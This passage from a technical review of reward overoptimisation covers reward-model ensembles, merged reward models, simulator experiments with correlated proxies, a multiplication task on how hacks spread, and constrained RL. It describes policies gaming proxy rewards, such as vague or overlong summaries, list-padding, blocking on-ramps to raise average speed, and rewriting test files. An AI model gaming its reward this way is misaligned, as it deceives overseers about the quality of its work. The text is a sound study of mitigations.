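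Some sample answers show that a policy can overoptimise less, as measured by the gold score, and still give false answers. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained against a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was "a major hub". The policy trained with the variance rule repeated itself less, but it placed the airport 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south.

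### Why scorers that agree on test data diverge

In the same experiments, a reward model's error on held-out comparisons didn't predict how well it withstood optimisation. The model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimise under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) investigated why.

A reward model is usually a language model pretrained on large amounts of general text and then fine-tuned on human comparisons. The researchers pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Each of the five started from different initial weights and was trained on a different sample of text. For each task, the researchers fine-tuned every model five times with different random seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering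 as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that don't contradict the article.

On held-out comparisons, the reward models looked interchangeable. The 3-billion-parameter models for Reddit summaries had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. They diverged once one of them had to choose the best of 64 summaries:

| Who scores the chosen summary | Average score |
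|---|---|
| The reward model that chose it | 2.88 |
| Others from the same pretraining run | 2.63 |
| Others from different pretraining runs | 2.35 |

Two models from the same pretraining run chose the same summary 43% of the time, and two from different runs did so 26% of the time.

Eisenstein and colleagues describe reward models as underspecified. The human comparisons largely determine how a reward model scores answers like those in the data, but its scores for unusual answers depend much more on what the network learned in pretraining. Models that share a pretraining run therefore share many errors. Optimisation moves the policy towards unusual answers. During reinforcement learning on the Reddit task, the reward models' rankings of the policy's answers became less correlated, especially under a weak KL penalty and between models from different pretraining runs.

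### Different pretraining, better ensembles

How well an ensemble works depends partly on how its members differ. In a best-of-64 test on the Reddit task, a larger reward model judged how often the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy. The win rate was 85.3% for single reward models, 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 90.0% for ensembles whose members differed in pretraining. Each ensemble had five members and used the mean of their scores.

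The choice of rule for combining scores mattered less than in Coste and colleagues' noisy-label runs. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and more cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on the Reddit task. The minimum and the median require the reward models to share a zero point, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a training term that pushed the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

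Reinforcement learning exposed larger differences. These are the larger reward model's scores for assistant policies trained against 220-million-parameter reward models, with the mean as the rule for both ensembles:

| β | Single reward model | Same pretraining | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

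At β = 0.3 the policy stays so close to its starting point that the ensembles make little difference. With a weaker penalty, the single reward model does badly, while the ensemble whose members had different pretraining reaches the highest score in the table. But its score also falls when β drops from 0.05 to 0.025, so it delays overoptimisation without preventing it. With reward models of 770 million parameters or more, the scores of ensembles of this kind did not fall in this way.

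These ensembles also gave better scores than single reward models at the same KL divergence. An ensemble therefore changes the policy that training reaches, by the test proposed at the start, unlike the KL penalty in the OpenAI experiments.

The larger reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as the smaller ones, so it may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore ran a second evaluation with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. Ensembles again beat single reward models, but this evaluation also showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from its starting point.

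### Exploits that the whole ensemble rewarded

The researchers then looked for habits that policies had learned from 770-million-parameter reward models and from ensembles that averaged the scores of models with different pretraining.

News summaries provide the clearest case. The reward was a model's estimate of whether the article supports the summary, and a summary that makes fewer specific claims is less likely to contradict the article. One article in the data reports that four brothers, aged 37 to 50, denied a charity fraud alleged to have taken place between 2008 and 2014. An invented summary such as "Four men appeared in court" would be consistent with the article but nearly useless. As the policies were trained, their summaries quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers, whether the reward came from the ensemble or from any one of its members.

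On the Reddit task, by contrast, the policies' summaries grew to about twice their original length and copied longer passages from the post. In the training data, people had preferred slightly longer summaries, but none nearly as long as these.

The assistant policies learned to write lists. In the human comparisons, about 8% of answers had a list format, among preferred and rejected answers alike. After training, about half of the policies' answers did, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members. The researchers tracked these habits only when the ensemble averaged its members' scores. A more cautious rule might have limited the lists, since some members seem to have rewarded them less. It would have helped much less with length or vagueness, which all five rewarded.

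Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well for borderline cases that resemble the training data, but not for cases far from it. If every member has learned that a somewhat longer summary is better, they may all extend that rule to very long summaries and so agree on a wrong score.

Differences in the labels probably explain much of the disagreement with Coste and colleagues, who reported that an ensemble and a small KL penalty together prevented overoptimisation. They took their labels from a gold judge and added random flips, so the noise wasn't biased towards any particular kind of answer. Human comparisons contain consistent preferences, such as the one for longer summaries, which every member of the ensemble can learn.

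### Cheaper substitutes

Five reward models take about five times as much computing power to train and run as one, and pretraining each separately takes far more. Researchers have tried to get the benefit of an ensemble from a single network.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tests a reward model with three final scoring layers on top of one shared body. With a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold judge, this model reduced the overoptimisation seen under standard PPO. A developer can still take the minimum of the three scores or measure their disagreement, but the scores all depend on the same internal features, which limits their diversity.

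WARM, a method that Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024, fine-tunes several reward models and averages their weights into one. Scoring an answer then takes no more compute than with a single model. However, the developer no longer has individual scores, so they cannot take the minimum or monitor disagreement. WARM also uses models from the same pretraining run, whose diversity is less useful than that of models from different runs.

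Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, merge parts of one model instead. They copy some of its layers into eight "experts". One expert processes every token, while a router chooses two, four or six of the other seven. After training on human comparisons, they combine the experts into a single ordinary network, giving the always-active expert 75% of the weight. They measured the cost with a 1.1-billion-parameter model:

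| Reward model | Training time | Time to score a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 1 hour | 382 ms |
| Ensemble of four | 4 hours | 1,544 ms |
| Experts before merging | 1.5 hours | 914 ms |
| Merged experts | 2 hours | 382 ms |

The merged model takes half as long to train as the ensemble and scores answers four times as fast. In PPO runs, the versions trained with four or six active experts generally earned higher gold scores than the four-model ensembles and WARM. The gold scores still fell after their peak, but by less than with a single reward model.

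The advantage was smaller when GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, was the judge. It chose the six-expert policy over the policy trained on the ensemble mean in 22% of comparisons, chose the ensemble-mean policy in 18%, and called the rest ties. The four-expert policy lost to the ensemble-mean policy, 12% to 17%. Even the six-expert policy beat the model from before reinforcement learning by only 36% to 29%.

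These reward models were also weak. The six-expert version agreed with human choices on 58% to 61% of comparisons across three test sets, where guessing would give 50%. The efficiency gains are convincing, but it is unclear whether merging would help a reward model that was already good.

### Does cautious offline training backfire?

Developers can also apply caution before reinforcement learning, by giving DPO a larger β during offline training on a fixed set of comparisons. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that policies trained this way exploit the reward more during later reinforcement learning, contrary to what one would expect.

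Qwen3-14B was trained with DPO at β = 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. Each version then went through reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems. The proxy reward was the average score from three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, and the true reward was the share of correct answers. The measure of hacking damage rose with β, from 31.1 at β = 0.31 to 43.0 at β = 1.00 and 145.8 at β = 2.38.

The evidence for a general pattern is very weak. The workshop paper reports no repeat runs with different seeds, although the protocol it recommends includes at least three. It describes the perfect rank correlation between β and damage as statistically significant, but three unrelated numbers would be in increasing order one time in six. The penalty during reinforcement learning also rose with β, so the runs can't separate the effect of cautious DPO from that of a stronger penalty later.

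The damage measure may be faulty. It divides each reward by its value at the start of the run, subtracts the true reward from the proxy reward, and adds up only the positive differences. In the low-β run, the difference fell as low as −3 million, probably because the first batch had no correct answers and the calculation divided by a tiny constant meant to prevent division by zero. An accuracy of 36% would then count as about 3 million, and every later batch with a correct answer would register no damage. If so, the low-β run's good result does not show whether it hacked less.

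The proposed explanation doesn't fit the measurements either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β makes answers less varied and pushes them away from the reward models' training data. But the entropy of the policies' outputs, a measure of their variety, was almost identical at all three settings, and the high-β answers were slightly closer to the training data. Their proposition is that entropy falls as β rises, but their proof in the appendix ends with entropy rising. Cautious offline training might still backfire in some circumstances, but this experiment gives little reason to expect it.

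### From 2023 models to present ones

The effect sizes in the two 2023 studies come from reward models with at most 3 billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to how much an ensemble of current models would help. Somewhat newer reward models still vary between training runs. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) trained ten reward models based on Gemma-2B with identical data and settings, and the ten gave widely different scores to the same answer about who created Superman.

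Banerjee and colleagues use this disagreement to adjust the KL penalty, multiplying the penalty for each answer by the variance of its scores. Across 80 training runs per method, the resulting policies had more consistent true rewards, estimated by a separate reward model, than policies trained with ordinary PPO. But the penalty falls to zero when the ensemble's scores for an answer are identical, even if they are all wrong.

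Ensembles of models from different developers have also had shared errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used four models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families to judge solutions to school mathematics problems. The reward was the average log-probability they gave the verdict "Yes". It rose more smoothly than with a single judge. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. One judge was the policy itself, which may have made the reward easier to exploit, but the other three stayed fixed throughout.

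Such an ensemble has more varied pretraining than five T5 models with different seeds, but the advantage may be shrinking. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites evidence that models from different developers make increasingly similar mistakes. In its experiments, when judges shared a doubt about a kind of correct answer, the trained model learned to refuse such answers even when it knew them. Using several judges together did not remove the problem.

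*Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of judge ensembles that score answers against written criteria, warns that filtering out answers on which the judges disagree may discard a case in which one judge correctly spots a safety problem that the others miss. It recommends auditing the trained policies separately for biases that the judges share, particularly in health and science.

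## Experiments in which the exploit is known

When researchers use another model to estimate the true reward, an exploit that fools that model counts as an improvement. Simulators and tasks with known answers avoid this problem because researchers can compute the true reward exactly, and so measure reward hacking directly. For example, a traffic simulator records how long every journey took, and a multiplication problem has one right answer.

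Experiments of this kind are less realistic. Researchers can write down the true reward only for fairly simple tasks, and they usually choose a task because they already know how a policy will hack the reward. Most of the policies below are also small networks that control agents in a simulator, not language models.

### Four simulators and their exploits

*Correlated Proxies* tests several penalties in four simulated environments:

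| Environment | What the policy controls | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | A few self-driving cars among human drivers | Mainly average speed | Mainly total commute time |
| Pandemic | Lockdown rules | Leaves out the political cost of decisions | Includes the political cost |
| Glucose | Insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient | Mainly the cost of insulin | The patient's health |
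| Tomatoes | A watering robot on a small grid | Watered plants, plus a bonus for standing in a sprinkler | Watered plants |

Average speed is a sensible proxy in ordinary driving, since commutes are shorter when traffic moves faster. But a policy that maximises average speed parks the self-driving cars on the motorway's on-ramps. This keeps traffic on the motorway flowing freely, but the drivers stuck on the ramps never reach their destinations.

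The researchers ran a fifth experiment, on RLHF, with a larger reward model as the judge. They didn't train a policy on its scores, because they found that a policy could hack the judge too with enough optimisation.

### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

*Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking by two conditions. First, the optimised policy must have a lower true reward than the reference policy, which is the threshold used so far. Second, the proxy must have been reasonable to begin with, meaning that its correlation ρ with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Without the second condition, training on the exact opposite of the true reward would count as reward hacking, even though that reward is not a proxy for the true one.

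The three-answer example meets both conditions. Under the reference policy, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.73, because the exploit is too rare to affect it much. After training with a KL penalty at β = 1, 93% of answers are exploits and the correlation is −0.96.

This definition leads to a guarantee. Write J for a policy's average true reward and J̃ for its average proxy reward, with σ and σ̃ for the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. For any policy that does only things the reference policy sometimes does,

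$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\tilde J(\pi) - \tilde J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\right)$$

The right-hand side is the gain in proxy reward minus a penalty for drift from the reference policy, measured by the χ² divergence. The penalty is larger when the correlation is weaker. The right-hand side is zero for the reference policy, so a policy that maximises it can't have a lower true reward than the reference policy. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. The researchers construct cases in which a better policy exists but the right-hand side never rises above zero.

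In the three-answer example, the policy that maximises the right-hand side gives 93% good answers and 7% exploits. Its true reward is 1.49, and the theorem guarantees at least 1.1. The best KL penalty reached a true reward of 0.247.

A developer has to know ρ to use the guarantee, but ρ is hard to estimate when exploits are rare. Here, most sets of 200 answers from the reference policy contain no exploit. The proxy and true rewards agree on every answer in those sets, so the estimated correlation is 1 and the formula sets the penalty to zero.

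### Penalising actions or penalising situations

In an environment with many steps, the χ² divergence in the theorem compares *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure gives the share of time it spends taking each action in each situation, usually with later steps counting for less. The usual KL penalty instead compares the probabilities that two policies give to each action in the same situation.

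The glucose simulator shows why it matters whether a penalty applies to actions or to situations. A policy can save money by giving slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy would. Each dose is close to what the reference policy might have given, so a penalty on actions stays small. But the patient's glucose level depends on all the doses so far, and the small shortfalls add up until typical levels are far outside the healthy range. A penalty on situations increases at those levels because they rarely occur under the reference policy.

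The researchers prove that this weakness is general. For essentially any penalty on action probabilities, there is an environment in which some policy improves the penalised objective while lowering the true reward. In their construction, the policy can stay in a good state or slip permanently into a bad one. Suppose the reference policy has a 1% chance of slipping at each step and the new policy has a 2% chance. The KL divergence between their actions in the good state is only 0.004 nats, but the new policy spends about a third more time in the bad state. If the chances are instead 0.1% and 0.2% and the task is ten times as long, the KL divergence is ten times smaller but the extra time in the bad state is about the same.

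For a language model that answers a single prompt, the two kinds of penalty are identical. The KL versions agree even if every token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. *Correlated Proxies* predicts that the two kinds will differ when models hold long conversations or use tools, but that depends on what counts as a situation. If it is the full transcript, the KL versions still agree, because a tool's own randomness is the same under both policies and cancels out. They differ if the penalty is based on the state of the outside world, such as the files an agent has changed.

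Penalising situations is harder to implement, because the model doesn't output their probabilities. The researchers train a second network, a *discriminator*, to distinguish situations the policy visits from those the reference policy visits. They use its output to estimate how much more often the policy visits each situation than the reference policy does, and subtract a penalty based on that estimate from the reward.

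### True rewards in the simulators

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes | RLHF (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
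| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL on situations and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | same as on actions |
| χ² on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | same as on actions |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that followed unpenalised training. In the traffic environment, the ordinary KL penalty also achieved about 70% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the pandemic and glucose environments, though, it left the policy about where it started, and no coefficient both prevented reward hacking and allowed a real improvement.

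In the glucose experiment, changing what the penalty measures made a large difference. With a χ² penalty on situations and actions, the policy achieved 86% of the improvement available from the true reward, but with the same penalty in the pandemic simulator it achieved only 11%.

Replacing KL with χ² mattered less, except in the tomato garden. In the RLHF experiment, χ² scored 0.13 higher than KL, which is within the variation between runs. The researchers also tried penalties based on situations but not actions. With these penalties, KL did slightly better than χ² in the pandemic simulator, at −10.24 against −10.68.

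These figures are optimistic for every method because the researchers chose the coefficients using the true reward. They report that χ² penalties and penalties on situations worked over a wider range of coefficients, which would help a developer who has to guess the coefficient.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but treat the true reward as unknown. They consider every reward function that has a correlation of ρ with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This *max-min* problem has an exact solution. With the proxy reward rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, the policy should maximise

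$$\rho\,\tilde J(\pi) - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \tilde J(\pi)^2}$$

The new term, J̃², reduces the penalty on drift that produces a matching gain in proxy reward, which makes the bound tighter. In the three-answer example, the best policy under this objective gives good answers 95% of the time and exploits 5% of the time. Its guaranteed true reward is 1.66, equal to its actual true reward.

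Liu and colleagues compared their method with the χ² penalty on situations from *Correlated Proxies*. They also ran that penalty with a more thoroughly trained discriminator, because the original training gave the discriminator only a few updates per round. These true rewards come from separate runs, so they aren't directly comparable with those above:

| Environment | Reference policy | χ² penalty, original training | χ² penalty, better discriminator | Max-min |
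|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 |

In the pandemic simulator, the original method scored below the reference policy, which is reward hacking by the method's own definition. The theorem still holds, but it assumes the exact χ² divergence, which a poorly trained discriminator can underestimate. Better discriminator training alone raised the score above the reference policy's.

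The max-min policies did much better under the worst reward function. On a scale where the reference policy scores 0 and one unit is one standard deviation, the worst-case score improved from about −19,600 to −268 in traffic, from −5.3 million to −63 in the pandemic simulator, and from −27.5 to −1.7 in glucose.

Those comparisons favour the new method because it was trained to maximise the quantity being measured. The scores are still negative, so each of these policies does worse than the reference under at least one reward function that correlates with the proxy as well as the true reward is assumed to. Under the true reward, the original method did better in the traffic and tomato garden environments.

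A variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. It had the best true reward in the pandemic simulator, at −9.90. Its worst-case score there fell from 0.65 to −0.17 when the evaluation included the political cost, a feature missing from training.

The study also includes a rare direct comparison with an ensemble, again in an RLHF experiment with a larger reward model as the judge. The reference policy scored 15.97, the ensemble 16.12, max-min 16.32 and the original χ² penalty 16.51.

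### When a hack spreads between prompts

The exploits in the simulators earn more proxy reward than honest behaviour. In RLVR, a hack and a correct answer usually earn the same reward, so the training process determines which one the model learns. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studies this case with a task small enough that every probability can be calculated exactly.

The task is to multiply two numbers from 2 to 9 and answer with one of the 100 two-digit strings. There are 64 prompts. The policy is a transformer with about 100,000 parameters. For each prompt, the check accepts the correct answer and one wrong one. In some runs every prompt has its own wrong answer, and in others several prompts, or all 64, share one. The check has the same number of errors in every run. Before reinforcement learning, the policy is correct 44% of the time, and on an average prompt about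 13% of its accepted answers are wrong.

When each prompt had its own wrong answer, training reduced hacks to 2.5% of accepted answers and raised accuracy to 97%. When all prompts shared one wrong answer, hacks ended at 16% on average and accuracy at 84%.

The explanation is that all prompts share the same network weights. Suppose the check accepts 37 as an answer to 3 × 4 but to no other prompt. Each time the policy answers 37 to 3 × 4, the update makes 37 more likely. The policy also sometimes answers 37 to other prompts, where the check rejects it, and those updates make 37 less likely everywhere, including for 3 × 4. If the check accepts 37 for every prompt, no update makes it less likely. To test this explanation, the researchers gave each prompt its own copy of the network, and the effect of prompts sharing a wrong answer disappeared.

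How far a hack spreads also depends on the learning rate. The ten runs with one shared wrong answer averaged 16% but ranged from 2% to 56%, and half ended with fewer hacks than they started with. Tripling the learning rate increased hacks in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. At ten times the original rate, wrong answers spread even when they were accepted on only one prompt.

The amount of error in the check therefore poorly predicts the damage. In another experiment, the check accepted one wrong answer shared across prompts and a different wrong answer for each prompt. The researchers then removed either the shared answer or the prompt-specific ones, eliminating 64 errors in each case. At the higher learning rate, accuracy was 38 points higher after removing the shared answer than after removing the prompt-specific ones.

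### Why the KL penalty brought the hacks back

Li and colleagues found that a KL penalty made the result worse when each prompt had its own wrong answer. At β = 0.3, the share of hacks stayed the same as before training, and accuracy was 0.821, compared with 0.978 without the penalty.

This follows from the closed-form solution, which gives every accepted answer to a prompt the same multiplier. Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt correctly 40% of the time and gives a wrong answer that the check accepts 5% of the time. At β = 0.3 the multiplier is about 28, and the best policy is correct 85% of the time and hacks 11% of the time. The ratio of correct answers to hacks is still 8 to 1, as it would be at any other β. Moving probability from the hack to the correct answer would earn no extra reward, because the check gives both answers 1, but it would increase the KL divergence.

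The formula also explains the size of the drop in accuracy. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the policy to reproduce a known mixture of correct, wrong and random answers. For that mixture at β = 0.3, the closed-form solution predicts an accuracy of about 0.82, with roughly 11% of answers being hacks and 7% being rejected by the check. The penalty therefore reduced accuracy in two ways, by preserving the hacks and by leaving the policy with some of its old errors.

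The same property would help in runs where hacks were about to spread, because the penalty would keep them near their original share. But a developer who can't recognise the hacks can't tell whether their run is one of these.

It is unclear how far these results carry over to large models. The researchers planted the wrong answers in the policy's initial training, so it never had to discover them, and each hack is one fixed string rather than a strategy. They suggest their mechanism could explain why some studies find that RLVR amplifies hacks and others don't. In *Countdown-Code*, for instance, rewriting the test file works on every puzzle, so no prompt would make that hack less likely. Nobody has yet measured this in a language model.

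### How this compares with the judge-based results

Both kinds of experiment show that a strong enough KL penalty prevents the worst damage, but that it doesn't distinguish good answers from exploits. In the multiplication task, the penalty preserves the existing ratio of correct answers to hacks, which may explain why the OpenAI team found that a penalty didn't raise the gold score at a given KL divergence.

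The simulator experiments don't show whether a KL penalty does more than early stopping. The main results in *Correlated Proxies* compare policies at the end of training, and an unpenalised run may have produced a good policy before collapsing.

In the OpenAI experiments, unpenalised training eventually lowered the gold score, so there was damage for a penalty to prevent. But in the multiplication task with separate wrong answers, unpenalised training was removing the hacks by itself, and the penalty stopped it from doing so. A gold-judge experiment in which a policy learns to write nonsense for a high score wouldn't show that a penalty can preserve hacks.

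The judge-based experiments also use a single prompt and answer at a time, so penalising actions is the same as penalising situations. They therefore couldn't have detected the failure in the glucose simulator, and their results may overstate how well the KL penalty works for agents whose small choices accumulate over many steps.

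## Reward against constraints: evidence from constrained training

In the glucose simulator, a policy could stay close to the reference policy at every dose and still harm the patient. Limiting a policy's distance from the reference is different from requiring it to meet a standard of behaviour. A developer may require that at most 1% of answers be harmful, but if the reference policy gives harmful answers 5% of the time, even an infinitely strong KL penalty leaves the rate at 5%. A policy can also move far from the reference without causing harm, for example by reformatting every answer.

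The three-answer example shows that distance from the reference policy predicts behaviour poorly. At β = 2, the best policy under a KL penalty is 0.49 nats away, and 11% of its answers are exploits. A policy that gives 99% good answers and 1% exploits is nearly five times as far away, at 2.30 nats.

### A fixed penalty and an adjustable multiplier

Constrained training states the requirement on behaviour directly. Let c(y) be the cost of an answer, for instance 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't, so that the average cost is the rate of harmful answers. The policy should earn as much reward as possible while its average cost stays at or below a limit d. The usual method combines the two in one expression, the Lagrangian:

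$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c(y)] - d\big) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(y) - \lambda\, c(y)\big] + \lambda d$$

The multiplier λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of cost. The term λd doesn't depend on the policy, so for a given λ the policy trains on the reward r − λc. A fixed penalty weight is therefore a multiplier that never changes, as *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains for a model trained with GRPO on a reward minus two weighted costs. Each fixed weight leads to some average cost, which the developer learns only after training.

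Constrained training adjusts the weight during the run. After each change to the policy, it measures the average cost Ĉ of the latest answers and updates the multiplier with a step size η:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat C - d)\big)$$

The multiplier rises when the cost is above the limit, so the next round of training penalises high-cost answers more. When the cost is below the limit, the multiplier falls, which lets training concentrate on the reward and any other constraints (*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

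In the three-answer example, suppose that the exploit has a cost of 1, the other two answers have none, and the limit is 0.01. The table shows the results with the KL penalty kept at β = 1 and with η = 5, assuming that the policy reaches its optimum after every update.

| Stage | Multiplier | Exploit's score minus penalty | Exploit's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 93.1% |
| After one update | 4.6 | 5.4 | 11.9% |
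| After two updates | 5.15 | 4.85 | 7.3% |
| Final value | 7.2 | 2.8 | 1.0% |

The first update adds 5 × (0.931 − 0.01) = 4.6 to the multiplier. Later updates get smaller as the exploit approaches its limit. The final policy has a true reward of 0.84, close to the 0.90 that training would reach with an error-free scorer at the same β.

The adaptive KL penalty of early RLHF, which steers towards a target distance, follows nearly the same rule:

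$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\,(1 + \eta\, e), \qquad e = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}} - D_{\mathrm{target}}}{D_{\mathrm{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right)$$

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, point out that when β is adjusted to meet a KL target, it acts as a Lagrange multiplier, with the target as the constraint's limit. An adaptive KL penalty is therefore also a form of constrained training, but it constrains the policy's distance from the reference model.

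### The price of a 1% limit

Holding the exploit to 1% costs far more true reward when the developer can use only the KL penalty:

| Method | Good answers | Exploits | True reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty alone, β ≈ 4.2 | 15% | 1% | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Cap on the exploit, with a KL penalty at β = 1 | 44% | 1% | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Cap on the exploit, no KL penalty | 99% | 1% | 1.93 | 2.30 |

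The KL penalty can limit the exploit only by limiting every change to the policy, so 84% of answers remain ordinary. Under the reward cap, the policy can replace all of those with good ones.

To apply the cap, the developer has to recognise the exploit, which black-box mitigations don't require. A developer who could recognise it perfectly could also give it a score of −5 and reach a true reward of 2. The capped policy gets only 1.93 because an exploit still earns more proxy reward than a good answer, so the policy uses its whole 1% allowance. A cap is more useful when the developer can set an acceptable rate of harmful answers but doesn't know how many points of reward to deduct for each one.

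Clipping at the right limit also achieves a true reward of 1.93 in this example, without having to recognise the exploit, but it loses more true reward when better answers exist. Suppose that the reference policy gives the excellent answer from the discussion of clipping, worth 6, one time in a thousand, in place of an ordinary answer. With the exploit capped at 1% and no KL penalty, the policy gives excellent answers the other 99% of the time, for a true reward of 5.89. With scores clipped at 2 and a very weak KL penalty, the true reward is only 1.97, because the excellent answer gets the same score as the good one, which is much more common.

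Worst-case scoring also rejects the excellent answer if a single ensemble member rates it below 2. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) raises the same objection to KL penalties, reward ceilings and cautious ensembles, which all guard against answers that the reward model can't score accurately but also discourage answers that it can.

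### Holding each reward model where quality peaks

One kind of constraint can be set without describing the exploit. Moskovitz and colleagues limited the proxy reward itself, reasoning that a reward model is useful only up to a score they call the *proxy point*, beyond which true quality falls.

The study trained GPT-2 to write the next line of an everyday conversation, using two rewards. METEOR measures how closely the line matches the original line in the data, allowing for synonyms and phrasing. The intent score is 1 if a classifier assigns both lines to the same category, such as "question" or "inform", and 0 otherwise. The study used the average of six other automatic measures as the true reward. Three measure overlap with the original line, and three measure variety of wording.

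To find the proxy points, the researchers trained policies on one reward at a time without a KL penalty and recorded all the scores during training. The true reward rose and then fell in both cases. Because the two rewards are correlated, the researchers also fitted a surface that predicts the true reward from both scores. Its highest point gave limits of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. These differed from the peaks found for each reward separately and produced better policies.

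The best-performing method then looked for the policy closest to the reference whose average scores *equal* these limits. Each reward has its own multiplier between −1 and 1. While a score is below its limit, a positive multiplier trains the policy to raise it. If the score overshoots, the multiplier can turn negative, and training pushes the score back down. A related method, which only required scores at or above the limits, let the intent score drift past its limit and ended with slightly worse results.

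Both methods achieved a higher true reward than PPO with fixed weights and an adaptive KL penalty. When the researchers trained for three times as long, the equality method also held up better than PPO, whose weights they had tuned for the original duration. Setting the limits 10% too low sped up early progress but left the policy at a lower level. Setting them 10% too high led to overoptimisation, because the policy kept raising its scores towards limits beyond the useful range.

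With a single reward model, such a constraint adds little to an ordinary KL penalty. Among policies with a given average score, the one closest to the reference has the same closed form as the best policy under a KL penalty, with β set to the value that produces that score. In the three-answer example, the best target for the average proxy reward is about 0.40, which gives the same true reward (0.247) as the best β. The constraint replaces the search for a good β with a search for a good target score. With two or more reward models, the constraint also sets the models' relative weights and changes them during training, which probably explains much of the improvement that Moskovitz and colleagues found.

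The limits come from measurements of true quality. The main method needed ten training runs to locate them, the same number Moskovitz and colleagues allowed for tuning the weights of ordinary PPO. They also tested a shorter method that searches for the limits within one run. It trains to a candidate pair of limits, measures the true reward and uses Nelder–Mead, a standard search method, to choose the next pair. A run of 256,000 steps performed well, while the main method took about 1.4 million steps including the search. But the range of achievable limits was small, so the search may have started near a good pair by luck. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that every version needs some access to the true objective, for instance by pausing training to ask human raters.

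The experiment is also a favourable test. The researchers chose a true reward that was known to fall under overoptimisation, and didn't intend it as a model of human preferences. They used it to set the limits and to judge the results.

In 2025, Dai, Chen and colleagues reimplemented the method as a baseline, using a learned reward model. They used the most conservative proxy point and clipped the multipliers directly. They think the method still keeps the policy too close to the reference because it doesn't distinguish answers that the reward model can score reliably from those it can't.

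Dai, Chen and colleagues propose constraining how far the policy departs from the reward model's training data. Their reward model also predicts which next tokens would be plausible in that data. If the policy chooses a token that the data doesn't support, training assigns that choice the lowest possible value and leaves all other values unchanged. The reward model agreed with a gold judge on 75.9% of comparisons between answers made only of supported tokens, but on only 58.1% of comparisons involving unsupported ones. They report less overoptimisation than with the baselines. The method can't prevent exploits that use only supported tokens, such as writing slightly longer summaries because human raters prefer them.

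### Separate models for helpfulness and harm

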